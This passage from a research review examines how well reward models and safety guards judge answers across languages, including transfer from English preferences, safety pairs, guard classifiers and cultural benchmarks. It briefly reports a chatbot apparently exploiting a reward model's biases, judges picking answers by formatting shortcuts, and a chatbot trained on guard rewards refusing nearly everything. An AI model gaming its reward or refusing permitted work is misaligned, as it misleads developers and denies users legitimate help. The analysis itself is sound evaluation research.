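On the 3B models, the English reward models did better in every comparison, by 3 to 6 points, so Hong and colleagues called English a lingua franca of reward modelling. On the 7B model, the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well, so the English advantage may reflect a weakness of small models.

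In Korean and Chinese, most of the English reward models' advantage comes from the reasoning category, which covers maths and code. On Chinese reasoning pairs, they beat the models trained on translated preferences by 27 points (Llama) and 17 points (Qwen 3B). On ordinary Chinese chat, they trailed by 14 and 11 points, with accuracies of 54.7% and 58.7%. A model trained on translated preferences would have been a better judge for a Chinese chatbot, despite its lower average.

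The Korean-trained 7B reward model got 73.5% of the Chinese chat pairs right, while the English-trained one got 55.0%. Neither was trained on Chinese preferences, so a lack of them doesn't explain the poor chat scores. Perhaps training on machine-translated text in any language helps a reward model do better on a machine-translated test.

The reasoning scores may also overstate the English models' skill. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that in RewardBench's maths pairs, the chosen answers put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that has learned to prefer boxes can pick the chosen answer without checking any maths. This would probably still work in Korean, since translation programs tend to leave formatting alone.

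### Do English preferences preserve what the base model knows?

Hong and colleagues explain the English models' success differently. Multilingual pretraining gives a model useful internal representations of many languages, and preference training can damage them. The researchers argue that training on English preferences does the least damage.

To measure the damage, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded the list of numbers, or vector, that its last layer produced for each version. They stacked the five vectors in a matrix and calculated how much of the total its largest singular value accounts for:

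$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

If all five vectors are identical, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero and $f = 1$. If they have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the five values are equal and $f = 0.2$. A rise in $f$ during training therefore means the model has begun to represent the languages more similarly.

The English reward models stayed closest to the base model, while the Korean ones moved furthest towards 1. The shift was larger for Llama than for Qwen, and Llama's versions trained on translated data also lagged further behind on average.

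Hong and colleagues also argue that these representations are worth preserving. They compared the lengths of the vectors that models use for individual words and word parts. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English, the distribution of lengths for English was clearly different from those for the other languages. In Llama and Qwen, the distributions were similar across languages, which the researchers take as a sign that both had learned all five languages well.

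This explanation is plausible but unproven. The evidence is a correlation in two small models, and errors in the translated training data could have caused both the larger shifts and the lower accuracy. A high $f$ is also not obviously bad. A judge that represented a Korean answer and its English translation identically would give them the same score, as a generic judge should.

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and they trained it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. When the English reward model scored the answers, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. The reward models trained on translated pairs did equally well in Chinese and worse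 in the other three. GPT-4o was the only judge, so we don't know whether Spanish speakers would have noticed the difference.

### How strong transfer and a large gap fit together

Hong and colleagues found that ArmoRM, the reward model that had labelled much of the training data, was 90.4% accurate in English, 80.1% in Spanish, 78.9% in Italian, 71.5% in Korean and 69.6% in Chinese. Guessing gives 50%, so most of what it learned from English is of some use in Chinese. But its error rate is more than three times as high in Chinese as in English, at 30.4% compared with 9.6%. M-RewardBench measures this loss of accuracy, while training experiments mostly test whether a reward model helps at all.

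A rough calculation shows how much a judge with 69.6% accuracy can still help. Assume that, among the drafts for one prompt, the true quality and the reward model's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The pairwise accuracy is then

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

and best-of-N achieves, on average, a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve. An accuracy of 90.4% corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.95$ and one of 69.6% to $\rho \approx 0.58$. ArmoRM would therefore deliver about 95% of the possible improvement in English and 58% in Chinese.

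The real fractions will differ, because benchmark pairs are not random drafts from one chatbot. But a developer who checked only whether the Chinese chatbot had improved would see a clear success and not notice the missing 42%.

### What happens when the preferences are Chinese from the start

Hong and colleagues showed that English preferences can be better for training a reward model than machine translations of the same preferences. This doesn't establish how English preferences compare with preferences from people who speak the target language.

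Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Cheems*, provide the most direct comparison. Their benchmark has about 2,500 Chinese prompts, roughly half from existing datasets and half from real users. Several language models wrote the answers, and human annotators ranked five for each prompt. Accuracies on the two halves (in %):

| Reward model | Prompts from datasets | Prompts from users | English RewardBench |
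|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsRM | 85.7 | 83.2 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.4 | 74.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 75.0 | 72.2 | 94.1 |
| ArmoRM | 71.5 | 67.7 | 90.4 |

ArmoRM's scores are close to the 69.6% it reached on the translated test, so its mediocre Chinese results are not just a product of bad translation. (How much of the drop from 90.4% is due to language is harder to tell, because the Chinese pairs may simply be more difficult than those in RewardBench.)

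The researchers trained their own model, CheemsRM, on Chinese preferences. GPT-4o labelled about 332,000 comparisons and people labelled another 38,000. The researchers first trained a reward model on the human labels, then used it to filter out inconsistent labels from GPT-4o. CheemsRM is 8 to 10 points more accurate than the best English-trained model. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the Nemotron model has 70 billion parameters.

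However, the same team built CheemsRM's training set and the benchmark, using the same annotation method and many of the same chatbots to write the answers. Some of the 8 to 10 points may come from training on those chatbots' answers and those annotators' judgments rather than from training on Chinese.

CheemsRM also reached 91.9% on the English RewardBench, slightly more than ArmoRM. Transfer therefore seems to work at least as well from Chinese to English as from English to Chinese, which makes it less likely that English is special as a training language. English may do well mainly because it has more and better preference data.

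A fairer test would train otherwise identical reward models on native preferences of similar quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, makes this easier because it includes 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages other than English, all labelled by fluent speakers. But 30% of them are in Chinese, only about 170 are in Indonesian, and none are in low-resource languages.

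### English reward models in recent multilingual training

CROCO is the most thorough recent training experiment. Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had two chatbots, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored all the answers. Its preference data were all in English, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.

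The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the one closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average score, rather than the lowest-scoring one, because earlier work in English had found that this pairing trains a model best. The chatbots then learned from these pairs with DPO. Its loss depends on which answer is better, so Zhang and colleagues expected the method to work as long as the reward model ranks answers correctly within each language, even if its scores are generally higher in some languages than in others.

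Training on all languages together had little effect on scores in a collection of reading, knowledge and grammar tests. EuroLLM-9B's scores changed by between −1.3 points (Italian) and +1.2 (German), and aya-3B's by between −0.5 and +0.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on translated answers was much worse, lowering EuroLLM-9B's scores in every language by between 3.8 and 9.9 points.

The gains were clearer on open-ended prompts. Qwen3.6, the more accurate of the two judges, preferred the trained EuroLLM-9B to the original 54 to 58% of the time, and the trained aya-3B 56 to 66% of the time. EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each language separately. However, no people rated the answers, and M-RewardBench, which the team used to check the judges, doesn't include any of these four languages.

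The chatbot's improvement in Danish does not show that the reward model judged Danish well. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM-9B on English answers only, and it improved on the Danish tests by 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 after training on Danish answers. Across the six languages, training in the test language gave a larger average gain than English-only training (0.85 points versus 0.4), but without Italian, whose results varied a lot, English-only training was slightly ahead.

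Some of the improvement may therefore reach Danish through the chatbot's own ability to transfer skills. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that when nine base models were trained in one language, much of the improvement carried over to others. The training used rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, instead of scores from a learned reward model. Wu and colleagues' best-of-N results are better evidence about the reward model itself, because best-of-N leaves the chatbot unchanged.

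In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the reward model scored a fixed set of answers once, before training. When it instead scored new answers throughout training, the chatbot's results on the Danish tests stayed within 0.2 points of where they began, compared with a gain of about 0.6 from the fixed set. Zhang and colleagues think the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model's biases. They call the result suggestive because they tested only one language and used fewer answers per prompt.

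*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) had more success with training on a chatbot's own new answers. The judge understood Norwegian but did not write it fluently. When native speakers rated fluency, the resulting chatbot won 79.7% of comparisons, against 60.0% for a chatbot trained on machine-translated answers. Much of the gain probably came from avoiding translated text, since even a little of it made the chatbot less fluent. But the experiment shows that a judge can help train a chatbot that writes better than the judge does.

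Transfer is least dependable for low-resource languages, where developers need it most. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages. *GRPO Beyond English* found a similar pattern without a learned reward model. Training on other languages helped less in Swahili and Telugu, while training data in those languages helped more.

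A reward model trained on English preferences may apply the wrong standard in another language, even if it handles that language well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends English-trained reward models as a starting point for new languages, but warns that a quality such as respectfulness doesn't carry over unchanged. In Japanese and Korean, for example, the right honorifics depend on who is speaking to whom, and a model can learn little about this from English preference pairs.

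## Can reward models tell harmless from harmful answers in other languages?

A wrong standard does the most damage in safety judgments, where a reward model has to prefer a plain refusal to a detailed, useful but harmful answer. Many models fail at this even in English. When Son and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, eight picked the harmful answer more often. Most judges do even worse in low-resource languages, but this drop is much smaller than the differences between models within any one language.

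A model can get such a pair wrong for two reasons. In a *comprehension* failure, it doesn't understand the text and may miss, for example, that an answer in Basque explains how to forge a prescription. In a *criterion* failure, it understands the text but rewards a good answer to a request that should have been refused. Training on more Basque text should reduce comprehension failures but won't fix criterion failures. It could even make those more consistent, because a model that understands Basque better is also better at recognising a useful answer.

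### Scores far below chance

The safety category of MM-Eval has 914 pairs in ten languages. The requests come from the test set of WildGuard, an English safety dataset with many adversarial requests, which try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Son and colleagues put the requests and their harmful answers through Google Translate. They then had GPT-4o-mini refuse each request with a detailed explanation and screened the refusals with OpenAI's moderation tool. The refusal always counts as the better answer. Accuracies of six of the models (in %):

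| Model | All ten languages | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 78.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 39.6 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 40.4 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 | 80.2 |
| FsfairX | 14.4 | 22.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 14.3 |
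| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

On 914 pairs, a random guesser would rarely score more than 3 or 4 percentage points away from 50%. GPT-3.5 was wrong 92% of the time, so it must be able to tell the two answers apart in almost every pair. Reversing its verdicts would make it the best judge in the table. Language can't be the main cause of its errors, because GPT-3.5 chose the refusal in only 6.5% of the English pairs.

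FsfairX, a classifier reward model, is among the best on the English RewardBench, and it beat Skywork in MM-Eval's chat and reasoning categories. But it gives higher scores to answers that do what the user asked, even when they are harmful. Bai and colleagues found the same problem in English in 2022, when their reward models for helpfulness did worse than chance on harmlessness.

A prompted judge's criteria depend partly on its instructions. The prompt that Gureja and colleagues gave their generative judges, adapted from an English one, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not harmlessness. Son and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with RewardBench's code, which has a similar prompt, so these judges probably had much the same instructions. A judge that prefers the harmful answer is then arguably following its prompt. Adding a sentence about safety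 to the prompt might change its scores considerably, whereas a classifier would need different preference data.

Son and colleagues suspect that the adversarial requests cause this result. If a reward model doesn't detect the harm in a disguised request, it will score a refusal as needlessly unhelpful, even if it normally favors safe answers. The pairs don't show whether the models miss the harm or detect it but don't penalize it. Either way, a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to comply with harmful requests.

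### What an unfamiliar language adds

Son and colleagues report that accuracy on the safety pairs was 18.4% lower in low-resource languages than in English. They don't say whether this means percentage points or a percentage of the English score, and their results by language match neither. Across 11 of the 12 models, average accuracy falls from 47.5% in English to 34.8% in Basque, Galician and Swahili, a loss of 12.7 points, or 27% of the English score.

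For the three best models in the table, almost none of this loss comes from Galician. Galician is so close to Portuguese and Spanish that a model can probably use what it learned from those languages. In Basque and Swahili, Skywork lost about 26 points and URM more than 35.

If models merely guessed when they could not follow the text, their scores would drift towards 50%. Suppose a model understands a share $c$ of the pairs as well as it would in English and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

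$$p = c\,p_{\text{en}} + (1-c)\times 50\%$$

Skywork's 64.5% in Basque would correspond to $c \approx 0.35$, as if it understood about a third of the pairs. But the formula does not fit URM, which scores below 50% in both Basque and Swahili. Prometheus 2 (8x7B), a generative judge, drops from 89.2% in English to 32.3% in Basque, where it mostly prefers the harmful answers rather than guessing. Perhaps such models can still tell that an answer addresses the request but can no longer tell that the request is dangerous. If so, weak comprehension can itself cause a criterion failure, which makes the two harder to separate in practice than in theory.

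Tülu 2.5 chose the refusal in 15% of the English pairs and 80% of the Thai ones. It probably responded to some superficial feature of the refusals rather than detecting harm better in Thai, since it ranks Hindi answers barely better than chance.

One such feature is fluency. In their quality checks, Son and colleagues found that the refusals read more fluently than the machine-translated harmful answers. They argue that this doesn't matter, because the refusal is then better in both respects. The labels are right, but a judge can choose the correct answer by preferring fluent Thai, without detecting any harm. The English pairs contain no translated text, so refusals should have less of this advantage there. The true loss from English to other languages is therefore probably larger than 12.7 points. Fluency can't explain the lowest scores, though, because GPT-3.5 preferred answers that were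 both harmful and less fluent.

Chatbots show a similarly mixed pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to harmful requests in ten languages. Its statistical model separated a chatbot's general robustness, the difficulty of the request, the difficulty of the language, and any remaining gap for a particular request in a particular language. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The remaining gaps were largely unrelated to overall translation quality, although severe mistranslations explained some of the most extreme ones. The study did not test judges, but the same method could separate the standard a judge applies from how well it understands a language.

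### When a refusal is the wrong answer

In some of M-RewardBench's safety pairs, the rejected answer is a needless refusal. In one Indonesian pair, the user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent at chess. The chosen answer gives chess tips, while the rejected one declines to help with hurting people. A judge that always preferred refusals would do well on MM-Eval but get these pairs wrong.

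Gureja and colleagues report how each of the ten best models changed between the English pairs and the translated ones. A selection, in percentage points:

| Model | Safety | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | −11.7 | −10.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | −11.5 | −20.4 |
| Command R+ | −9.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −8.5 | −1.8 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 | −20.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −3.2 | −1.6 |
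| Llama 3 70B | +2.9 | −2.4 |

On M-RewardBench, the ten models scored an average of 5.7 points lower in safety in other languages than in English. How much a model lost in ordinary chat was a poor guide to how much it lost in safety. Command R+ and Llama 3.1 70B judged chat almost as well in other languages as in English but lost 8 to 10 points in safety, while URM judged safety almost as well but lost more in chat. Refusals tend to follow a formula, which may make them easy for URM to recognise even in languages where it struggles to compare two ordinary answers. But M-RewardBench doesn't include Basque or Swahili, in which URM did badly on MM-Eval.

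These figures leave out each model's starting score, so a model whose score changed little may still be a poor judge. Llama 3 70B gained points, but the newer Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.5, so the gain doesn't indicate a trend across Meta's models.

The native speakers who checked M-RewardBench's labels at first preferred some of the helpful but harmful answers. They had no trouble with the language, so their only mistake was applying the wrong criterion. Sensible people could also disagree with some of the labels. For example, when an Indonesian user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a large number of sleeping pills, the benchmark ranks an answer that declines to discuss it above one that warns of serious complications and death.

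### Do purpose-built safety classifiers do better?

Companies that need a safety filter often use a guard, a model trained only to label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Its training data, often together with a written list of harm categories, define what counts as harmful. Guards should therefore mostly avoid the problem that made FsfairX and GPT-3.5 fail, and their main remaining difficulty should be understanding the text.

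Developers usually measure guards by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares many of them on toxic prompts from a multilingual test called RTP-LX. Three of its results (F1, in %):

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
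| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |

WildGuard, which was trained on English data, recognises toxic prompts very well in English but misses most of them in Arabic, so the problem is its comprehension rather than its criterion. Meta's Llama Guard 3 does about equally badly in every language, including English, so language is not its main problem. *SingGuard* (2026) also tested Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX and found a precision of 95% but a recall of only 29%. The model probably doesn't count much of this material as harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does well in most languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. Users can therefore partly choose the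 criterion, though the choice hardly mattered on this test.

Harmful prompts are easier to spot than harmful answers. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built the standard multilingual test for answers in *PolyGuard*, using GPT-4o to translate WildGuard's English test set into 16 other languages. The test has about 29,000 pairs of a prompt and an answer. They also trained their own guard models on 1.91 million examples, about three quarters of them machine-translated and the rest from real conversations. The best, with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 87.1% on harmful prompts but only 74.1% on harmful answers. On answers, Llama Guard 3 reached 65.7% and DuoGuard, another multilingual guard, reached 38.0%.

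Part of the shortfall may come from the labels. Kumar and colleagues had three people label a sample of texts in each language, both in English and in translation. The majority verdicts on the two versions agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on the same scale as kappa, was 0.94), so translation rarely changed whether people saw a text as harmful. But the raters agreed with one another much less, with an alpha of 0.46, which limits how closely any guard can match their labels.

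Newer guards have improved on these results. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1% on PolyGuard's test answers for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, trained on PolyGuard's training data. The developers measured this themselves and may have averaged differently from Kumar and colleagues. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English (about 13 of roughly 280) and 22.2% in Hindi (about 63 of roughly 280).

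*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers an explanation for such gaps in discussing an earlier version of its guard. A guard may reason well in Hindi but not have learned how to separate harmful from harmless content in that language, because its training included no borderline cases in Hindi. This would be a third kind of problem, between problems of comprehension and problems of criterion, and training examples in the language should help.

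### Guards against general reward models

These results don't directly show whether a guard does better than a general reward model on the same text. Kumar and colleagues tested no reward models, and Son and colleagues tested no guards. But both took their harmful answers from WildGuard's test set, so a rough comparison is possible.

*SingGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 57% of the harmful answers in PolyGuard's test set, with a precision of 96%. Its accuracy was 92%, but a guard that approved every answer would reach 83%, because only about 17% of the answers are harmful. If Llama Guard 3 flagged the same share of harmful answers in MM-Eval's safety pairs, and didn't flag the refusals paired with them, it would rank 57% of the pairs correctly. Guessing at random on the other 43% would bring its accuracy to about 79%.

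Of the 12 models that Son and colleagues tested, only Skywork did better than that, with 81.7%. The same calculation gives HaloGuard 2.0 about 89% in Hindi, the language where its recall drops most. A good guard would therefore probably beat almost any of these reward models at telling refusals from harmful answers. The estimate favors guards in one respect, because PolyGuard's test set contains no Basque or Swahili. Newer reward models may well match guards.

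Using a guard to double-check a judge may help less than one would hope, because both often miss the same harmful answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared a safety judge called Jev with two guards on the original English WildGuard test set. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of those 30, when only about 3 would be expected if its errors were independent of Jev's. WildGuard confidently passed 16 of them. There is little reason to expect fewer shared errors in Hindi.

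A guard also cannot replace a reward model in training, because it accepts both refusals and safe, useful answers. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained chatbots with a guard's verdicts as the only reward. The results matched or beat training with a reward model alone, but a small chatbot ended up refusing nearly everything. A developer who wants a helpful chatbot still needs a model that scores helpfulness, and that score must not outweigh the guard's verdict.

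### Harms that a translated test leaves out

The safety requests in MM-Eval, M-RewardBench and PolyGuard's test set are translated from English, so they mostly cover dangers that occurred to people writing in English. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) instead paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, roughly 900 per language. The writers labelled each prompt *global* if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or *local* if understanding it requires knowledge of a culture or its history.

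A question about how to kill oneself is an example of global harm. One of the local examples, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. An outsider may just find the question odd, but the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. A reward model that handles Filipino very well could still miss the harm if it hadn't learned who the Badjao are, and could prefer an answer that politely lists reasons not to educate them.

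Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These shares partly reflect how each group of writers decided what counted as local. Of the English prompts, 42% were local, so an English test translated into Filipino would omit harms local to the Philippines and may also include harms local to English-speaking countries.

Training on local safety examples led to fewer harmful answers than training on global ones, even on global prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues trained a chatbot with DPO on mostly general-purpose data, with 15% safety examples. When the safety examples were all local, 8.0% of its answers to global prompts were harmful, compared with 12.2% when they were all global. On local prompts, the figures were 7.6% with local examples and 10.7% with global ones.

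However, GPT-4 counted the harmful answers, and it missed many. Aakanksha and colleagues also asked native speakers to label the answers to a sample of prompts in six languages. The speakers considered 56.7% of the original chatbot's answers harmful, while GPT-4 flagged only 30.8%. The two agreed on 66.8% of answers. The paper describes this agreement as high, but the three figures imply that people alone flagged about 30% of the answers and GPT-4 alone under 4%. GPT-4 therefore missed about half of the answers that native speakers considered harmful, but rarely flagged ones they considered harmless.

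The figures pool all six languages and both kinds of harm, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 misread the answers, lacked the local knowledge or applied a laxer standard. All of Jev's confident errors in English were also missed harms, so language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 did rank the original chatbot and its three trained versions by safety in the same order as the native speakers. A developer could have used it to identify the safest version, but as a filter it would have let through about half of the harmful answers.

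## Can they judge helpfulness where users and cultures differ?

A reward model that lacks local knowledge can also misjudge answers to harmless requests. When a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, an answer that is right in Texas can be useless in Seoul, and a reward model may process Korean perfectly without having learned the difference. Judging the solution to an equation doesn't require local knowledge, because the solution is the same in both places.

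Judgments of correctness seem to carry over well between languages. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, gave four reward models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, to exam questions in physics, maths, chemistry and geography. The models averaged about 76% accuracy in Korean and 77% on English translations of the same pairs. On harder science questions, all four did much worse than chance in both languages, so the difficulty of the question mattered far more than its language.

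Helpfulness depends more on the user, partly because the relevant facts can be local. *KMMLU* (2024), a knowledge test built from Korean exams, notes that the English test it is modelled on assumes knowledge of the American legal system. KMMLU's own questions cover topics like the ecology of the Korean Peninsula and the Korean nurses' code of ethics. Norms are harder to check than facts, because people in the same country may disagree about things like how bluntly to turn down an invitation.

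Forms of address matter too, since a Korean answer with the right content can still sound rude. English preference pairs contain little information about this, and translating them doesn't help much, because a translation program will often put both answers in the same register.

### Accuracy and changed verdicts in chat

M-RewardBench has an ordinary chat set with 296 pairs per language and a harder one with 407. On the ordinary set, URM and the implicit reward model Tülu 2 DPO each scored more than 20 points lower in other languages than in English. The seven generative judges among the ten best models each dropped by less than 3 points.

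On the harder set, the generative judges lost 6.1 points on average, slightly more than the other three models (4.8). Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.6 points and Tülu 2 DPO only 2.3. Generative judges therefore seem to cope well with other languages when the better answer is easy to spot, but less well when it isn't. (A model that is already poor at the harder English pairs has little accuracy to lose, which may explain Tülu's small drop.)

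The Chat category also accounted for most of the verdicts that changed between languages, although Gureja and colleagues give a breakdown by category for only six generative judges in Indonesian.

MM-Eval's 444 chat pairs are a better test of what users want because they don't depend on translated labels. Volunteers wrote and ranked them in seven languages. The 12 models that Son and colleagues tested scored in a surprisingly narrow range, from 63.1% to 74.8%. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 25 points in reasoning but by less than 2 in chat.

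People disagree about chat answers too, as Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers did, so even an excellent judge might not score much higher.

The scores also provide little evidence about differences between languages. Their standard deviation across languages averages 5.8 points, about what chance alone would produce with roughly 63 pairs per language.

Models that were better at choosing refusals in MM-Eval's safety category tended to do worse in chat, with a correlation of −0.55 across the 12 models. Skywork had the highest safety score but scored 63.5% in chat, while FsfairX, which usually preferred the harmful answer, scored 73.7%. This fits the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues found in English. But 12 models are too few to rule out chance, and Prometheus 2 (8x7B) did comparatively well in both categories.

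### Three Indonesian disagreements

A verdict may change between languages because cultures differ, or because the original label was doubtful. Gureja and colleagues had team members who spoke Indonesian or Spanish choose the better answer in 50 random pairs, and give three Indonesian examples in an appendix. The appendix text presents them as cases where the speaker disagreed with the English label, but the caption says that a reward model disagreed with the speaker.

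The first is the question about destroying an opponent at chess, where the label ranks playing tips above a refusal. There is no obvious cultural difference. The Indonesian verb *menghancurkan* can be as figurative as "crush", and the mention of chess makes the meaning clear. The label seems right in both languages, and the disagreement more likely comes from a reward model interpreting the verb too literally than from an Indonesian wanting the refusal.

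The second is the question about sleeping pills, where a refusal is labeled better than a warning about the dangers. This label is doubtful in English too, because the warning gives no instructions and might deter someone in danger. A refusal could be better if it also offered support. The user's location would then matter, because a crisis line in the United States is of little use to someone in Jakarta.

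Culture may play a part in the third case. An anxious user has read that herbs such as valerian root or kava can help. The chosen answer refuses to explain how to prepare them at home, while the rejected one welcomes the interest in natural remedies and gives general guidelines. Herbal drinks called *jamu* are a common home remedy in Indonesia, so the refusal may seem stranger there than in the United States. But plenty of Americans would also want the guidelines. Kava has also been linked to liver damage, which is a reason for caution anywhere.

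Comparing one Indonesian speaker's preference with a benchmark label can't show whether the disagreement is cultural or the label is wrong. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the English versions to English speakers as well. If the English speakers also preferred the herbal guidelines, the label would be the problem.

### A benchmark for cultural knowledge

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB to test cultural differences directly. It has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, each identified by its language, in four domains:

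- commonsense knowledge, such as what to do before entering a Japanese home
- values, based on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey
- safety, based mostly on existing collections of toxic text
- linguistics, which mainly covers idioms

For each prompt, a judge has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25%. To produce the best answer, the researchers gave a strong language model reference material about the right culture. For the other three, they gave models material about the wrong one, so that a question about China might receive an answer based on American or Mexican customs. The table shows a selection of the results (in %):

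| Judge | Kind | German | Chinese | Thai | English | Arabic | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | generative | 83.4 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | generative | 85.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 78.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | classifier | 75.3 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

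These scores are better than they look next to those from MM-Eval, because picking the best of four answers requires a judge to rank it above three others. If the three comparisons were independent, a score of 76.5% would mean getting each one right about 91% of the time.

Seven of the ten best judges were generative models. Their prompt included instructions to check each answer for cultural knowledge, values and norms, which classifiers don't receive. Part of the generative models' lead may therefore come from instructions that revealed what was being tested.

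Arabic had the lowest scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of training data. But a lack of data can't explain why the two generative judges did almost as badly in English. The mix of prompts may explain this better. Values, the hardest domain, make up 39% of the prompts in English, Spanish and Arabic, but only 24% in the other seven languages. Qwen3-235B's three lowest scores are in those same three languages.

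Results also differed most between cultures in the values domain. Safety was the easiest domain, with most scores around 80%, in sharp contrast to MM-Eval. CARB's safety prompts come from different sources, and its judges were explicitly told to consider safety.

In English linguistics, classifiers unexpectedly did better than generative judges. One prompt asks for the most appropriate way to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The "best" answer thanks the colleague, mentions other commitments and adds "I'd love to join another time". One of the "worse" answers also thanks the colleague, says the person can't make it and ends with "maybe I can join next time". The generative judges gave these answers nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to notice fine differences, but many English speakers would probably agree with the judges.

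### Whose standard does CARB measure?

CARB's labels do not come from polling people in the ten cultures. The commonsense questions started as English descriptions of each culture, which GPT-4o turned into questions and translated. Students then refined the prompts and checked a sample of 200 sets per culture. They received the source material to learn about the culture and back-translations to help them understand the text, which suggests that many were not from that culture. The main text gives their agreement as over 80%, but the appendix reports 81% on whether the rejected answers were factually wrong and only 72% on whether the chosen ones were culturally appropriate.

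The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a judge recognises facts about a culture, and less whether it can tell which of two factually accurate answers a Thai user would find more helpful.

CARB scores do seem useful for cultural knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had 20 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from each of four chatbots, then graded the chosen answers on three tests of regional and cultural knowledge. CARB's ranking of the reward models correlated with their success in every case, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.83, compared with 0.02 to 0.41 for M-RewardBench. When the team used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning instead, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

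### Do judges rely on surface features?

A reward model could do well on CARB without understanding much, for example by favouring answers that mention the right country. To test this, Zhang and colleagues edited answers to 300 commonsense questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. One edit, which should affect the score, changed the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. The other three removed the name, changed the answer's language or rephrased the sentences.

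The best of the five classifiers and the best two of the five generative judges reacted strongly to the changed fact and little to the other edits. The remaining seven did the opposite. The abstract's claim that reward models rely mainly on surface features applies only to the weaker models.

Even for those, the test is not entirely fair. An answer in Spanish does not help a user who asked in Arabic, so a good judge should lower its score, even though the language is a surface feature if only the answer's cultural content matters. Removing a country's name can also make an answer less clear.

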